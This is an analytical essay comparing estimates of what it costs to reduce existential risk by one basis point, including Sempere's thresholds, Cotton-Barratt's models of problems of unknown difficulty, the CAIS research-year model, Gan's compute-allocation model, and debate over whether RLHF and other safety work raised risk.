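Vasco Grilo collected the cost-effectiveness bars that various people had proposed and took the median, a reduction of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ in existential risk per dollar. At that rate, lowering the risk by one basis point (10⁻⁴) would cost about $460 million.

Grilo has used the number in two ways. In *How much donations are needed to neutralise the annual x-risk footprint*, Grilo (2022) treated it as the marginal cost-effectiveness of the Long-Term Future Fund, and calculated that about $1 a year would cancel an average person's share of existential risk. If the price stayed constant, cancelling everyone's share would cost about $8.4 billion a year. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) called the same number a median bar, which is more accurate because what people say they would accept from a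 project isn't evidence about what a fund achieves. Grilo also noted that, as far as he knew, people always guess such reductions directly.

SoGive's *Thresholds #1: What does good look like for longtermism?*, from a group that advises donors, reproduced and extended Grilo's list and tentatively suggested that donors use the median. Its own calculations, based on the value of future lives, went as high as £2.5 × 10⁵⁵ for someone who expects a vast future and thinks the present is extremely dangerous. One reader asked what the threshold was for, arguing that a donor comparing existential risk with global health should use the same value of a life for both, and that a donor choosing among existential-risk projects could fund the best ones until the money ran out. SoGive replied that a threshold also helps a donor decide when to save money for later, as in Open Philanthropy's last-dollar rule.

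Another commenter thought work on slowing down AI could easily cost as little as $1 million per basis point. They also argued that a high risk from AI makes ordinary charity less valuable. If saving a life usually adds 40 years but humanity has only five years left, a donor who would have paid £5,000 to save a life should pay only £625. The health benchmark in these comparisons therefore also depends on beliefs about AI.

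Linch was right to worry that other people would build on the estimate. According to Sempere, an unpublished document by Thomas Kwa, another member of the movement, used Linch's number to derive prices for many of the movement's activities. Grilo and SoGive also drew their lists partly from Linch's answer. Linch said that others had reached similar figures independently, and the respondents above used different methods. But those methods shared many of the same inputs, especially the movement's budget and Ord's estimate of total risk.

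### Ten ways to set a threshold

SoGive also commissioned Sempere's review, which he published in July 2026, several years after writing it. He goes through ten ways of judging what a reduction in existential risk should cost.

| Strategy | Recommended? |
|---|---|
| Randomised trials | No |
| Shapley values | No |
| Natural experiments | No |
| Estimating the risk reduction directly | Maybe |
| Comparing the relative value of projects | Maybe |
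| Estimating intermediate outputs | Yes |
| Sanity checks and thresholds | Yes |
| Other funders as a benchmark | Not really |
| Expert intuition | In moderation |
| Scoring projects with a rubric | No |

A randomised trial would need many copies of the world. Shapley values would need even more, because they divide the credit for a result among its contributors by comparing what different combinations of them would have achieved. Natural experiments are more realistic. For example, a fellowship could follow the applicants just above and just below its admission bar, but few projects have enough participants. Sempere rejects rubrics because a project that scores twice as many points need not be twice as valuable.

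He recommends estimating intermediate outputs, such as quality-adjusted papers or policy meetings, although comparing different outputs requires judging their relative value. He also recommends using thresholds, because a funder who only has to accept or reject a project often needs only a very rough estimate.

Sempere wanted to use the Long-Term Future Fund as a benchmark but gave up the idea. The fund's returns diminish steeply, so the benchmark would move whenever the fund's income changed. He thinks its bets might be a hundred times as valuable in one year as in another. The fund spends about an hour on each grant, so a more careful evaluator should be able to do better. Funders can also act strategically: if two of them prefer the same project, either can hold back, let the other pay for it, and spend its own money on its second choice. If each funder takes the other's refusal as evidence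 against a project, a good project may get nothing from either.

Sempere proposes three thresholds. The most demanding is about $5.4 million per basis point, with a range of $1.5 million to $13 million. He gets this by dividing the money available for reducing existential risk, $3 billion to $15 billion, by a total risk of 7% to 30%. At that price the money would eliminate the risk entirely, so he would fund anything cheaper enthusiastically.

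Sempere's estimate, at the other end, is about $3 billion per basis point, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion. He imagines a project that reduces existential risk from 100% to 0% by employing 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each. He would reject anything more expensive, which would normally include the pathogen work that Open Philanthropy used as its floor.

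The middle threshold comes from technical AI safety research. Sempere guesses that the field has lowered existential risk by 0.01% to 2%. He puts its size at 300 to 10,000 people, the average career so far at three to seven years, and the cost per person at $70,000 to $150,000 a year. These guesses give a project cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $27 million. He leaves out any harm the field may have done, though he acknowledges that its total effect might be negative. SoGive's editors suspected that the risk reduction was larger, the field smaller and careers shorter, all of which would lower the cost per basis point. They also suspected that each person cost more, which would raise it.

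The model's mean is $94 billion per basis point, about 3,500 times its median, because in some simulated cases the field has achieved almost nothing and the cost per basis point becomes enormous. Averaging benefit per dollar instead, as the CCM does, gives Sempere's model a mean of 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or about $7.4 million per basis point. This figure is the right one for a funder interested in expected value.

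Sempere's review also incorrectly converts his earlier reading of the CCM's megaproject, a 0.6% reduction in risk, into $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. Even if the 0.6% is an absolute reduction, the cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

### Newer claims from funders

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, an October 2025 appeal to large donors, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) claimed that it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its main funder. It did not express this comparison in basis points of existential risk.

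It gives four reasons. Good Ventures turns down some promising grants, including some to conservative policy groups. Policy organisations gain credibility from funders who suit their audience, so a group working on European policy benefits from European money. A single large funder has blind spots, and Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to expand its technical safety grants. The field is also small relative to the risk and receives about a twentieth of the philanthropic money that goes to climate change.

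These are sensible reasons to expect outside money to do more good, but the article contains no calculation behind "two to five". It also doesn't estimate the cost-effectiveness of Good Ventures' marginal grants, so the claim can't be converted into dollars per basis point. The last reason also applies to Good Ventures' own next dollar, so it can't explain why an outside donor's dollar would do better.

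Matching might explain part of the multiplier. Many grantees want only a minority of their income from Good Ventures, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. Good Ventures would otherwise have spent that dollar on a marginal grant. If a dollar does *v* times as much good at the grantee as in a marginal grant, the donor's dollar adds *v* and Good Ventures' dollar adds *v* − 1, for a total of 2*v* − 1. When *v* is 1, the match adds nothing. A multiplier of two requires a *v* of 1.5, and a multiplier of five requires a *v* of 3.

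The marginal dollar now adds to far more spending than it did in 2021, when one respondent to Linch's question noted that the Long-Term Future Fund had spent less than $6 million in its history. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff expected to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI grants in 2026. Diminishing returns should have made a basis point more expensive, but the staff report many more concrete opportunities and qualified researchers than in the recent past. They also describe a shortage of people to find and assess grants. A cost in dollars per basis point leaves out these people's labour unless the modeller adds it, as Linch did for the proposed fund.

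### Evidence and definitions

The table puts the main figures in one unit, including an early estimate from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Its *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* very roughly estimates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01% would cost $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion a year.

| Author and date | Method | Type | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
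| AI Impacts | Very rough range | Project cost, per year | $1.1 billion–$3.5 trillion |
| Cotra, 2021 | Faster response to pathogens | Last dollar, conservative | $20 billion |
| Linch, 2021 | Extrapolation from one project | Bar | $100 million–$1 billion |
| Khorton, 2021 | Present lives at $5,000 each | Value | $3.5 billion |
| Sempere, 2021 | Present and discounted future lives | Value | $70 billion or more |
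| Forum respondent, 2021 | Risk added by losing $2 billion | Last dollar | $154 million |
| Forum respondent, 2021 | Assumed advantage over global health | Project cost | $34 million–$340 million |
| Grilo, 2022 | Median of other people's bars | Bar | $460 million |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | CCM megaproject, converted | Project cost | $625 million |
| Commenter on SoGive | Guess about slowing AI | Project cost | $1 million |
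| Sempere, 2026 | All funding divided by all risk | Bar, ambitious | $5.4 million |
| Sempere, 2026 | Technical AI safety field | Project cost, average | $1.8 million–$1.25 billion |
| Sempere, 2026 | Largest project humanity could mount | Bar, upper limit | $3 billion |

The largest gaps between estimates come from differences in definition. Sempere's two figures, $70 billion and $5.4 million, differ by a factor of about 13,000 because the first values present and future lives and the second divides a budget by a risk, not because he came to think safety work was that much more effective. His $70 billion is higher than Khorton's $3.5 billion entirely because it counts future years.

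The bars depend on wealth in the same way. If the money available for reducing existential risk doubled, Sempere's bar would rise from $5.4 million to $10.8 million, even though the projects themselves had not changed. The cluster between $100 million and $1 billion therefore mostly shows what a movement with roughly $50 billion felt able to pay in 2021. That range agrees with the CCM's megaproject and with the surveys of researchers, but those figures also rest on judgement, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

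"One basis point" can also mean different things. Linch counted any event that permanently cost more than half of the future's potential value, while AI Impacts counted only extinction. Even with a shared definition, the size of an absolute reduction depends on all the other risks. A commenter on the .01% Fund imagined a project that eliminates a 1% risk. The project removes 100 basis points if there is no other danger, but only one if other, independent dangers have a 99% chance of destroying humanity, because the total risk then falls from 99.01% to 99%. Someone who is very pessimistic about AI will therefore find work on pandemics up to a hundred times as expensive per basis point as an optimist does, even if they agree on what the work achieves. The commenter preferred to measure the proportional increase in the chance of survival, which is about 1% in both cases.

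The real uncertainty about research is easiest to see within a single estimate of project cost. Sempere's cost estimate for technical AI safety spans a factor of about 700. His figures for salaries and career length each vary by little more than a factor of two. His estimate of the field's size varies by a factor of 33, though a better headcount could narrow that range. His estimate of how much risk the field has removed varies by a factor of 200, and he justifies that range only by saying that the effect is probably not negligible and surely below 5%.

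## How do modellers estimate what research effort does to risk?

Sempere guessed directly how much risk the safety field has removed, and his range spans a factor of 200. Other modellers have tried more structured methods. Some derive the effect of research from ignorance about how hard the problem is, or assume that every doubling of research removes the same share of the risk. Others ask experts. A model made for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, measures the amount of research instead of its effect on risk.

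### Problems of unknown difficulty

Around 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford considered how to prioritise problems when nobody knows how hard they are, even to within a factor of ten. His examples included building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture in number theory, and writing down a concrete description of human values.

He assumed that each problem has a difficulty, meaning an amount of effort that solves it completely, while anything less achieves nothing. The modeller doesn't know the difficulty but can name a lowest plausible value, A, and a highest, B. Cotton-Barratt suggested spreading the probability evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. The difficulty is then as likely to lie between $1 billion and $2 billion as between $10 billion and $20 billion. On this log-uniform distribution the distance from A to B is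 ln(B/A), and a field that has spent x has covered ln(x/A) of it:

*chance of success by effort x = ln(x/A) ÷ ln(B/A)*

Suppose that solving alignment costs somewhere between $10 million and $1 trillion (invented figures), with a 20% chance that the cost falls in each of the five tenfold ranges between them. Each doubling of spending within those limits adds ln 2 ÷ ln 100,000, or about 6 percentage points, to the chance of success. Once the field has spent $1 billion, it has a 40% chance of having succeeded.

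Another $10 million on top of the $1 billion adds ln 1.01 ÷ ln 100,000, or about 0.09 percentage points. The same sum adds 6 points, about 70 times as much, when it raises spending from $10 million to $20 million. If the field has spent its $1 billion and the problem is known to be unsolved, the difficulty must lie above $1 billion. The remaining range spans only a factor of 1,000, so the next $10 million adds ln 1.01 ÷ ln 1,000, or about 0.14 points.

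Bad guesses about the limits have little effect on the model's results. Raising B to $100 trillion lowers the last figure from 0.14 to 0.09, and A does not affect it at all. Past spending matters much more, since the chance of success per dollar is roughly inversely proportional to it. The formula becomes unreliable near the upper limit. Once spending passes about 37% of B, each further failure raises the estimated chance that the next dollar will succeed, because the model assumes that a solution costs no more than B.

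Alignment may also be unsolvable at any level of spending. If the chance of this is 30% (another invented figure), failing to solve alignment after spending $1 billion raises it to 42%, and the next $10 million adds about 0.08 percentage points to the chance of success.

Knowing something about the problem can also rule out logarithmic returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a forum post, gives the example of a pile of trash in a backyard, where the cost of hauling it away is roughly proportional to the amount. Other problems have a high minimum cost. When COVID emerged, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have produced a vaccine and delivered it to billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. Alignment might also have a high minimum cost if researchers have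 to test a solution on very large AI systems.

The assumption that a problem is either solved or not is harder to accept for alignment. In a second essay, Cotton-Barratt considered whole fields. If a field contains 50 problems with difficulties spread as above, each doubling of the effort on all of them should solve about three, and a funder could check whether it does. This model fits alignment if each solution removes some risk by itself. If safety instead requires solving three independent problems, each with a 40% chance of success so far, the chance of solving all three is 6.4%. Doubling the effort on each problem adds 3.3 percentage points to that chance, and doubling it again adds 4.3. In that case, returns per doubling rise at first, so a small field could look nearly useless shortly before it became valuable.

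### What a deadline does

Without a deadline, extra money mainly brings a solution forward. If a field spends $1 billion a year, another $10 million brings it forward by less than four days. But alignment research has a deadline if a solution is useless once dangerous AI systems exist. Extra money then matters only if it brings the field's total spending by that date up to the amount needed to solve the problem. So x should be the total expected by the deadline, not the total so far.

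The table continues the example, with $1 billion spent and no solution. The last column assumes that a solution would reduce existential risk by 10 percentage points.

| Total spending by the deadline | Chance of a solution by then | Added by another $10 million | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 10% | 0.072 points | $14 million |
| $10 billion | 33% | 0.014 points | $69 million |
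| $100 billion | 67% | 0.0014 points | $690 million |

A nearer deadline makes success less likely but extra money more valuable, because other funders contribute less before the deadline. This holds only if money is equally effective however fast the field spends it. Some research takes years of consecutive steps, and a near deadline could make extra money for that research less valuable.

The costs per basis point fall within the range of the estimates in the previous section, although the calculation uses almost no information about alignment. This is another reason to treat agreement between such estimates as weak confirmation. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, turned the model into a formula for the expected benefit per dollar. The formula resembles the framework that GiveWell and 80,000 Hours used to compare problems, and it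 mathematically defines the framework's term "tractability", which means how readily more work leads to progress on a problem.

### A fixed reduction per doubling

Another family of models assumes that each doubling of research removes the same share, r, of the remaining risk:

*remaining risk = initial risk × (1 − r)^(number of doublings)*

The student who estimated the value of a safety career in 2026 used this rule with a default r of 5%, based on a forum commenter's suggestion of 5% to 10%. The student found no measurement of r and didn't expect anyone else to have one. A thousandfold increase in research removes about 40% of the risk if r is 5%, and about 65% if r is 10%. The economist Charles Jones's model of optimal safety spending also requires a guess at how effective the spending is.

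The commenter's range is close to what the ignorance model gives. Cotton-Barratt considered a Pareto distribution for someone with no idea of a problem's scale. If z dollars have failed to solve the problem, the next dollar has an α/z chance of success, where the constant α sets how quickly the chance of continued failure shrinks. Every doubling of spending cuts that chance by the same proportion, 5% if α is 0.074 and 10% if α is 0.152. In the log-uniform example, the doubling from $1 billion to $2 billion has a 10% chance of success. This similarity is only weak support for the range, because both sets of figures are guesses.

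The student was in the first year at the University of Pennsylvania and wanted to know what joining the field after graduating in 2029 would achieve. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The career lasts 3.6 years, because it ends in about 2033 with the arrival of AGI, or artificial general intelligence.
2. Junior researchers produce less than average. The student took the size of the gap from a study of Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers produced 15% of the output. The career then amounts to 1.7 average research-years, in a field with a total of about 15,000.
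3. The student counts only 30% of this, since someone else might have taken the job. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, reported that its applications were growing 1.8-fold a year and the number of working researchers only 1.25-fold, which suggests that not every applicant is easy to replace.
4. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%, and about 90 billion present and future people are at stake.
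5. GiveWell's top charities save a life for $4,000.

The student reported that the career does as much good as $13.6 million given to those charities. The student then lowered the estimated value of the donations, because a child saved from malaria might soon die in an AI catastrophe or might have been saved anyway by a benevolent AI. After that adjustment, a donor would have to give about $5.1 million a year to match the career.

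The stated defaults produce only about half the reported figure. Adding 1.7 research-years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling, which at 5% per doubling cuts the risk by one part in 119,000. Multiplying that by 0.75%, by 30% and by 90 billion people gives about 1,700 expected lives, or $6.8 million. The spreadsheet behind the result probably used a setting that isn't given in the text.

In the comments, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out a much larger error. The student had attributed the 0.75% risk to Samotsvety, but the member said the group's estimate was 25%. Changing only that figure would make the career worth about $450 million. The member thought the other parameters looked about right, but the student suspected that more of the numbers were wrong, having used an AI system to find sources and draft part of the text. The student now endorses the article only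 as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

The same correction changes the cost of reducing risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). Suppose a research-year costs $200,000 (an invented figure), so the field's 15,000 research-years cost $3 billion. If each doubling of research-years cuts risk by 5% of its current level, the next basis point costs about $600 million when the initial risk is 0.75%, and about $16 million when it is 25%.

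Commenters objected to the missing term for harm and to the comparison with GiveWell. They said a donor convinced by the argument would give to safety research instead, and would need to give far less than $1 million a year to match the career's impact. The student replied that the comparison was for people who care about global poverty and doubt the risk from AI.

### Asking people

Most expert surveys collect estimates of how high the risk is. The student's sources included a forecasting tournament in which 89 people with strong records on other questions put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while 80 experts on the subject put it at 3%. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was 5% and the mean about 9%. These answers can supply the initial risk in the formula above, but to estimate r, modellers need to ask how much lower the risk would be with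 more research.

David Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, a charity that prepares for global food shortages. He and several co-authors have compared AGI safety with resilient foods, which people could still produce if a nuclear war blocked the sunlight. One version of the resilient-foods model relied partly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and another on the judgement of one of the authors. Resilient foods came out ahead in both. Comparing the two versions is a useful check on how far the result depends on whose judgement the modeller uses, but it would not reveal a mistake shared by the survey respondents and the author.

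Modellers can also use judgements about risk to estimate how productive research is. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) does this with two estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's worked example, humanity has a 75% chance of losing control of AI if development continues at full speed, and a 40% chance under stricter safety requirements. Gan interprets the 40% as the risk with a 12-month pause in which safety research continues.

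The model measures danger as a hazard, the probability of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39, since 1 − e^−1.39 is 0.75, and a 40% chance corresponds to 0.51. For a year's pause to lower the chance from 75% to 40%, a year of safety research at the normal rate has to cut all later hazards by about 64%. The model uses this estimate of research productivity throughout.

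Gan calls the interpretation a modelling choice and acknowledges that it makes safety research productive. If part of the fall from 75% to 40% came from closer supervision of AI systems, research would deserve less credit. Gan also runs a case in which the two judgements are 25% and 10%, but the proportional cut in hazard is the same, so this case varies the level of risk and barely changes the assumed productivity of research.

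### Counting research instead of risk

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) commissioned a model to compare programmes that bring people into safety research. The modellers decided not to estimate risk, because that would have needed strong assumptions about how research leads to better outcomes. They used quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) as their unit instead. One QARY is a year of work now, at peak productivity, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them).

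*QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt*

The integral runs over a 60-year career. The scientist-equivalence weight is 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student. Relevance compares the topic with adversarial robustness. The time discount makes research done a year from now worth 20% less than research done today. A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs with it minus the number without it.

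In the simplest example, a $100,000 programme raises the safety relevance of 100 researchers' work from 0 to 0.01 for 60 years. Each researcher contributes 0.6 QARYs, so the programme yields 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million. The full model gives much more varied results.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for young students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
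| Funding a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

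According to the model, an informal gathering at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, was about 170 times as cost-effective as paying a scientist to do safety research. The gathering cost about $15 per participant, which implies that roughly 350 people attended and that the average guest's attendance was worth 0.4 QARYs, or about five months of an average scientist's work on adversarial robustness.

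That is hard to believe, but the steps leading to it look reasonable. The model assumes that guests shift their research very slightly towards safety after the social and that the effect lasts for years. Many guests are professors, each of whom counts as ten scientists. The social scored 34,000 QARYs per $1 million with only costs and participants included. The score rose to 77,000 with weights for different types of researcher and to 394,000 with relevance, then fell to 29,000 after discounting and the chance of people leaving the field. A survey of guests a year later could test whether their research had shifted, which is an advantage over estimating risk, but such a small effect would be difficult to detect.

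The modellers don't recommend spending everything on socials, which stop working well at larger budgets. They also note that Atlas had broader aims, which the unit doesn't measure. The ranking also depends on the discount rate, and the undergraduate stipends come first if the rate is low enough. At the default 20%, a research-year today is worth six research-years in eight years' time, when a current undergraduate might be finishing a PhD. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% *more* valuable each year, because later AI systems will be better to study, would value a research-year today at only 0.23 of one then.

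To convert QARYs into basis points of risk, a modeller still has to estimate the chance that the research affects the risk at all, and the size of the effect if it does. The other methods combine these two unknowns into a single guess. QARYs also add up linearly, so the ten-thousandth counts as much as the first, while the log-uniform and per-doubling models have steeply diminishing returns.

CAIS's modellers suggested that an organisation could fix an exchange rate between QARYs and other goals. If, for illustration, paying scientists lowers existential risk at Linch's price of $100 million per basis point, then one basis point takes about 17,000 QARYs. At that rate, a basis point would cost $3.6 billion through the Atlas Fellowship and under $600,000 through NeurIPS socials. The socials could not deliver a whole basis point at that price, because it would take more than 110 of them, each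 as well attended and persuasive as the first.

### When AI systems do the research

All these models assume that people do the research, at a roughly known cost per year. AI agents now do part of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that in mid-August the company used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a November report by OpenAI gave an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher.

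The cost has also grown. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds that the company's spending is doubling about once a month.

The agents are also succeeding more often. When researchers gave them tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 23% without help in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Performance varies a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 75% failure rate on complex code for running models.

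Research has sped up by much less than the number of agents suggests. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year and 1.6 times as fast when it was written. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Agent workdays are therefore a poor substitute for research-years in a QARY or per-doubling model.

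Whether AI agents make research cheaper depends on how much the researcher costs. A scientist who costs $1 million a year, or $4,000 per working day, becomes 60% more expensive with $2,400 a day of AI use, so the cost per unit of research stays the same if the scientist works 1.6 times as fast. For an independent researcher who costs $150,000 a year, the same AI use multiplies the total cost by five, and the research would have to go five times as fast to break even. Such a researcher would probably use much less AI, and the first few dollars of it should help the most. Even expensive extra research may be worth buying if a deadline is close and there is no time to train more people.

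AI labour also shrinks one person's share of the total research. The student's model divides a career by 15,000 research-years. If agents contribute the equivalent of another 45,000 before the deadline, the same career is worth about a quarter as much. An exception is early work that makes the later, automated research more trustworthy or directs it to better questions, because its value grows with the amount of research that follows. The per-doubling formula can't represent this because it counts every year of research equally.

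AI agents also speed up the development of dangerous systems. If they make safety and capability research three times as fast, researchers will have done no more safety work by the time they reach a given level of capability. The effect on risk therefore depends on whether agents help safety research more than capability research. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher could also work on alignment, but says it cannot assume that progress on safety will keep up.

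As agents take over more of the work, computing power could limit research more than the number of researchers does. Gan models a lab that initially gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, during an 18-month period in which AI surpasses the best human experts. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, and multiplies every later hazard by e^−S. With a share s of the lab's computing power, the stock grows each month by

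*0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)]*

The first half inside the bracket represents learning that needs no dedicated computing power, such as studying AI systems already in use. The second half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and quadrupling it speeds up learning by half. But because knowledge accumulates, doubling the share for the whole 18 months leaves the hazard about 27% lower at the end.

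In the main result, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, and the lab uses the freed computing power for extra safety research. It shifts the most computing power near the start, since knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the more optimistic case.

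If the lab spread the same sacrifice evenly, it could roughly triple its safety share. That is about one and a half doublings, so the cuts are roughly 20% to 30% of the risk per doubling, several times the student's 5%. Most of the difference comes from the judgement that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, so Gan's results are not evidence that the student's figure is too low.

Gan also asks whether the extra computing power should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research improves safety more, because slower progress leaves more time to learn before each dangerous level of capability, but it also delays the benefits of better AI. In the main scenario, taking it from customers sacrifices less for the same gain in safety if they will receive more than 63.5% of the lab's computing power once the period ends; below that share, capability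 research is the better source.

A funder can't convert these results into dollars per basis point, because the model contains no prices. The model also assumes that a regulator can decide how the lab divides its computing power and enforce that decision. In August, security restrictions on OpenAI's Astra models reduced the computing power they received for one kind of training by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. This suggests that most of the computing power freed by a restriction may go to other projects unless a rule or a grant reserves it for safety research.

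## How does the chance of doing harm change the estimate?

Most of the models in the previous section assume that research either lowers risk or does nothing. The CCM's alignment presets also allow for harm. They assume a 30% chance that a project's effect, if it has one, is bad. That 30% is a guess, but people in the field have described several ways alignment research could raise risk.

### Research that makes AI more useful

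In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Alignment researchers at OpenAI worked on RLHF as a first step towards supervising more capable systems. It also helped turn language models into products people wanted to use.

Ngo (2026), who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, tells this history in *What just happened?*. He cites OpenAI's finding that human raters preferred a model trained with RLHF to one more than 100 times as large trained without it. ChatGPT grew out of that work and out of WebGPT, a project to let models browse the internet. WebGPT's leader had justified the project partly as a way to make models more honest. DeepMind researchers presented their chatbot Sparrow as alignment work, and it later contributed to Gemini. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's CEO, said of that period, "You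 needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

Faster progress counts as harm because it leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them.

Paul Christiano, who did much of the early work on RLHF, still defends it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, though he doesn't think progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. A critic in the post's discussion treated ChatGPT as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The reply was that people had badly underestimated language models and would have realized this soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. Another guess in the discussion was that if ChatGPT raised total investment by 2% to 5%, it might have brought artificial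 general intelligence forward by one or two weeks.

Those weeks can be converted into basis points of risk. McAleese (2022) guesses in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that each year of alignment research lowers existential risk from AI by about one percentage point, so losing one or two weeks adds 2 to 4 basis points. In Gan's model, where a year's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, losing the same time adds roughly 70 to 130 basis points. To make up for the lost time, RLHF must have reduced risk by at least that much. A modeller who thinks safety research is very productive must therefore also count more harm from anything that shortens the time available for it.

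Christiano's other defence was that early investment slows progress later. If investors notice AI late, they may suddenly invest heavily, and the resulting jump in progress could be more dangerous than a gradual rise. Ngo objects that safety researchers found a version of this argument for speeding up almost every input to AI progress, so no input would remain to slow progress later. Several of these researchers now also think that AI systems could soon improve themselves rapidly through better software alone. If so, using up the spare hardware early has only brought rapid self-improvement closer.

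The benefits are even harder to estimate than the lost time. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems whose work is hard to check, answered Ngo in the discussion of *What just happened?*. He accepts that alignment research speeds up commercialisation, and thinks this is more or less inevitable because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. But he doesn't think this shows net harm, because current systems could do far more damage than they do, and they mostly write out their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Ngo replied that things had gone better than expected mainly through luck. But he also isn't confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world, and doesn't believe anyone can reliably work it out. The history is good evidence that RLHF made AI more useful, but it doesn't show whether the work raised or lowered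 risk overall.

When alignment research also advances capabilities, the relative size of the two fields counts in its favour. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, estimates that capabilities research receives about 100 times as much investment as alignment research. A result that adds the same amount to both fields therefore increases alignment research by a percentage about 100 times as large. RLHF may be an exception, because much of its effect on capabilities came from the money that ChatGPT attracted.

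Some alignment techniques don't make AI more capable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to a model's training data to make the model better aligned, with a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also explains that developers are more likely to adopt a technique with a low "safety tax", meaning that it reduces capability only slightly and is easy to implement. A technique that improves the product has no safety tax, so the alignment research that companies most want to use may also be the research most likely to speed them up.

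### False assurance

A safety measure can also encourage a company to build or release something more dangerous. *AI Safety* (2024) compares this to giving equipment to a climber who is bound to fall eventually. The equipment lets her climb high enough for the fall to kill her, when she would otherwise have fallen early and broken a few bones.

The argument assumes she is certain to fall. If the equipment gives her an even chance of never falling, it is worth having unless a fall from the greater height is more than twice as bad as one from the lower height. People who expect alignment to fail whatever anyone does should take the analogy seriously, but it is much weaker for those who think the research might succeed.

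According to *When is AI safety research harmful*, whether safety research does harm also depends partly on the AI deployer's attitude to risk. A company that tolerates a fixed level of danger will use each safety improvement to release a more powerful system, leaving the danger unchanged. If the company also overestimates the improvement, the danger will rise.

There is little direct evidence that safety work speeds up AI development. In the discussion of Ngo's post, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalled how the company used to advise researchers to answer questions about existential risk. They were to call such talk alarmist and say that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design" because it had a team of experts building it. That shows DeepMind using its safety team to reassure people, but not that it released anything earlier as a result. Another commenter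 argued that a developer who can't align its current model can't sell it, and so can't pay for the next one. If that is right, even a real improvement in safety keeps development going when it would otherwise have stalled.

### Talent and prestige

Safety researchers can also strengthen a company just by working there. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind when its leaders were paying little attention to language models. According to a history of DeepMind that Ngo quotes, his arrival "tipped the balance", and in 2020 he started work on the company's first large language model.

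DeepMind would probably have built one before long without him. But people at several companies could use this defence about each other. Ngo suspects that the team behind ChatGPT expected someone else to launch a similar product if they didn't, and the people most likely to do so were also researchers who said they were motivated by alignment. Their combined effect may have been large even though each person's counterfactual effect was small. A model that evaluates one grant at a time leaves out this combined effect.

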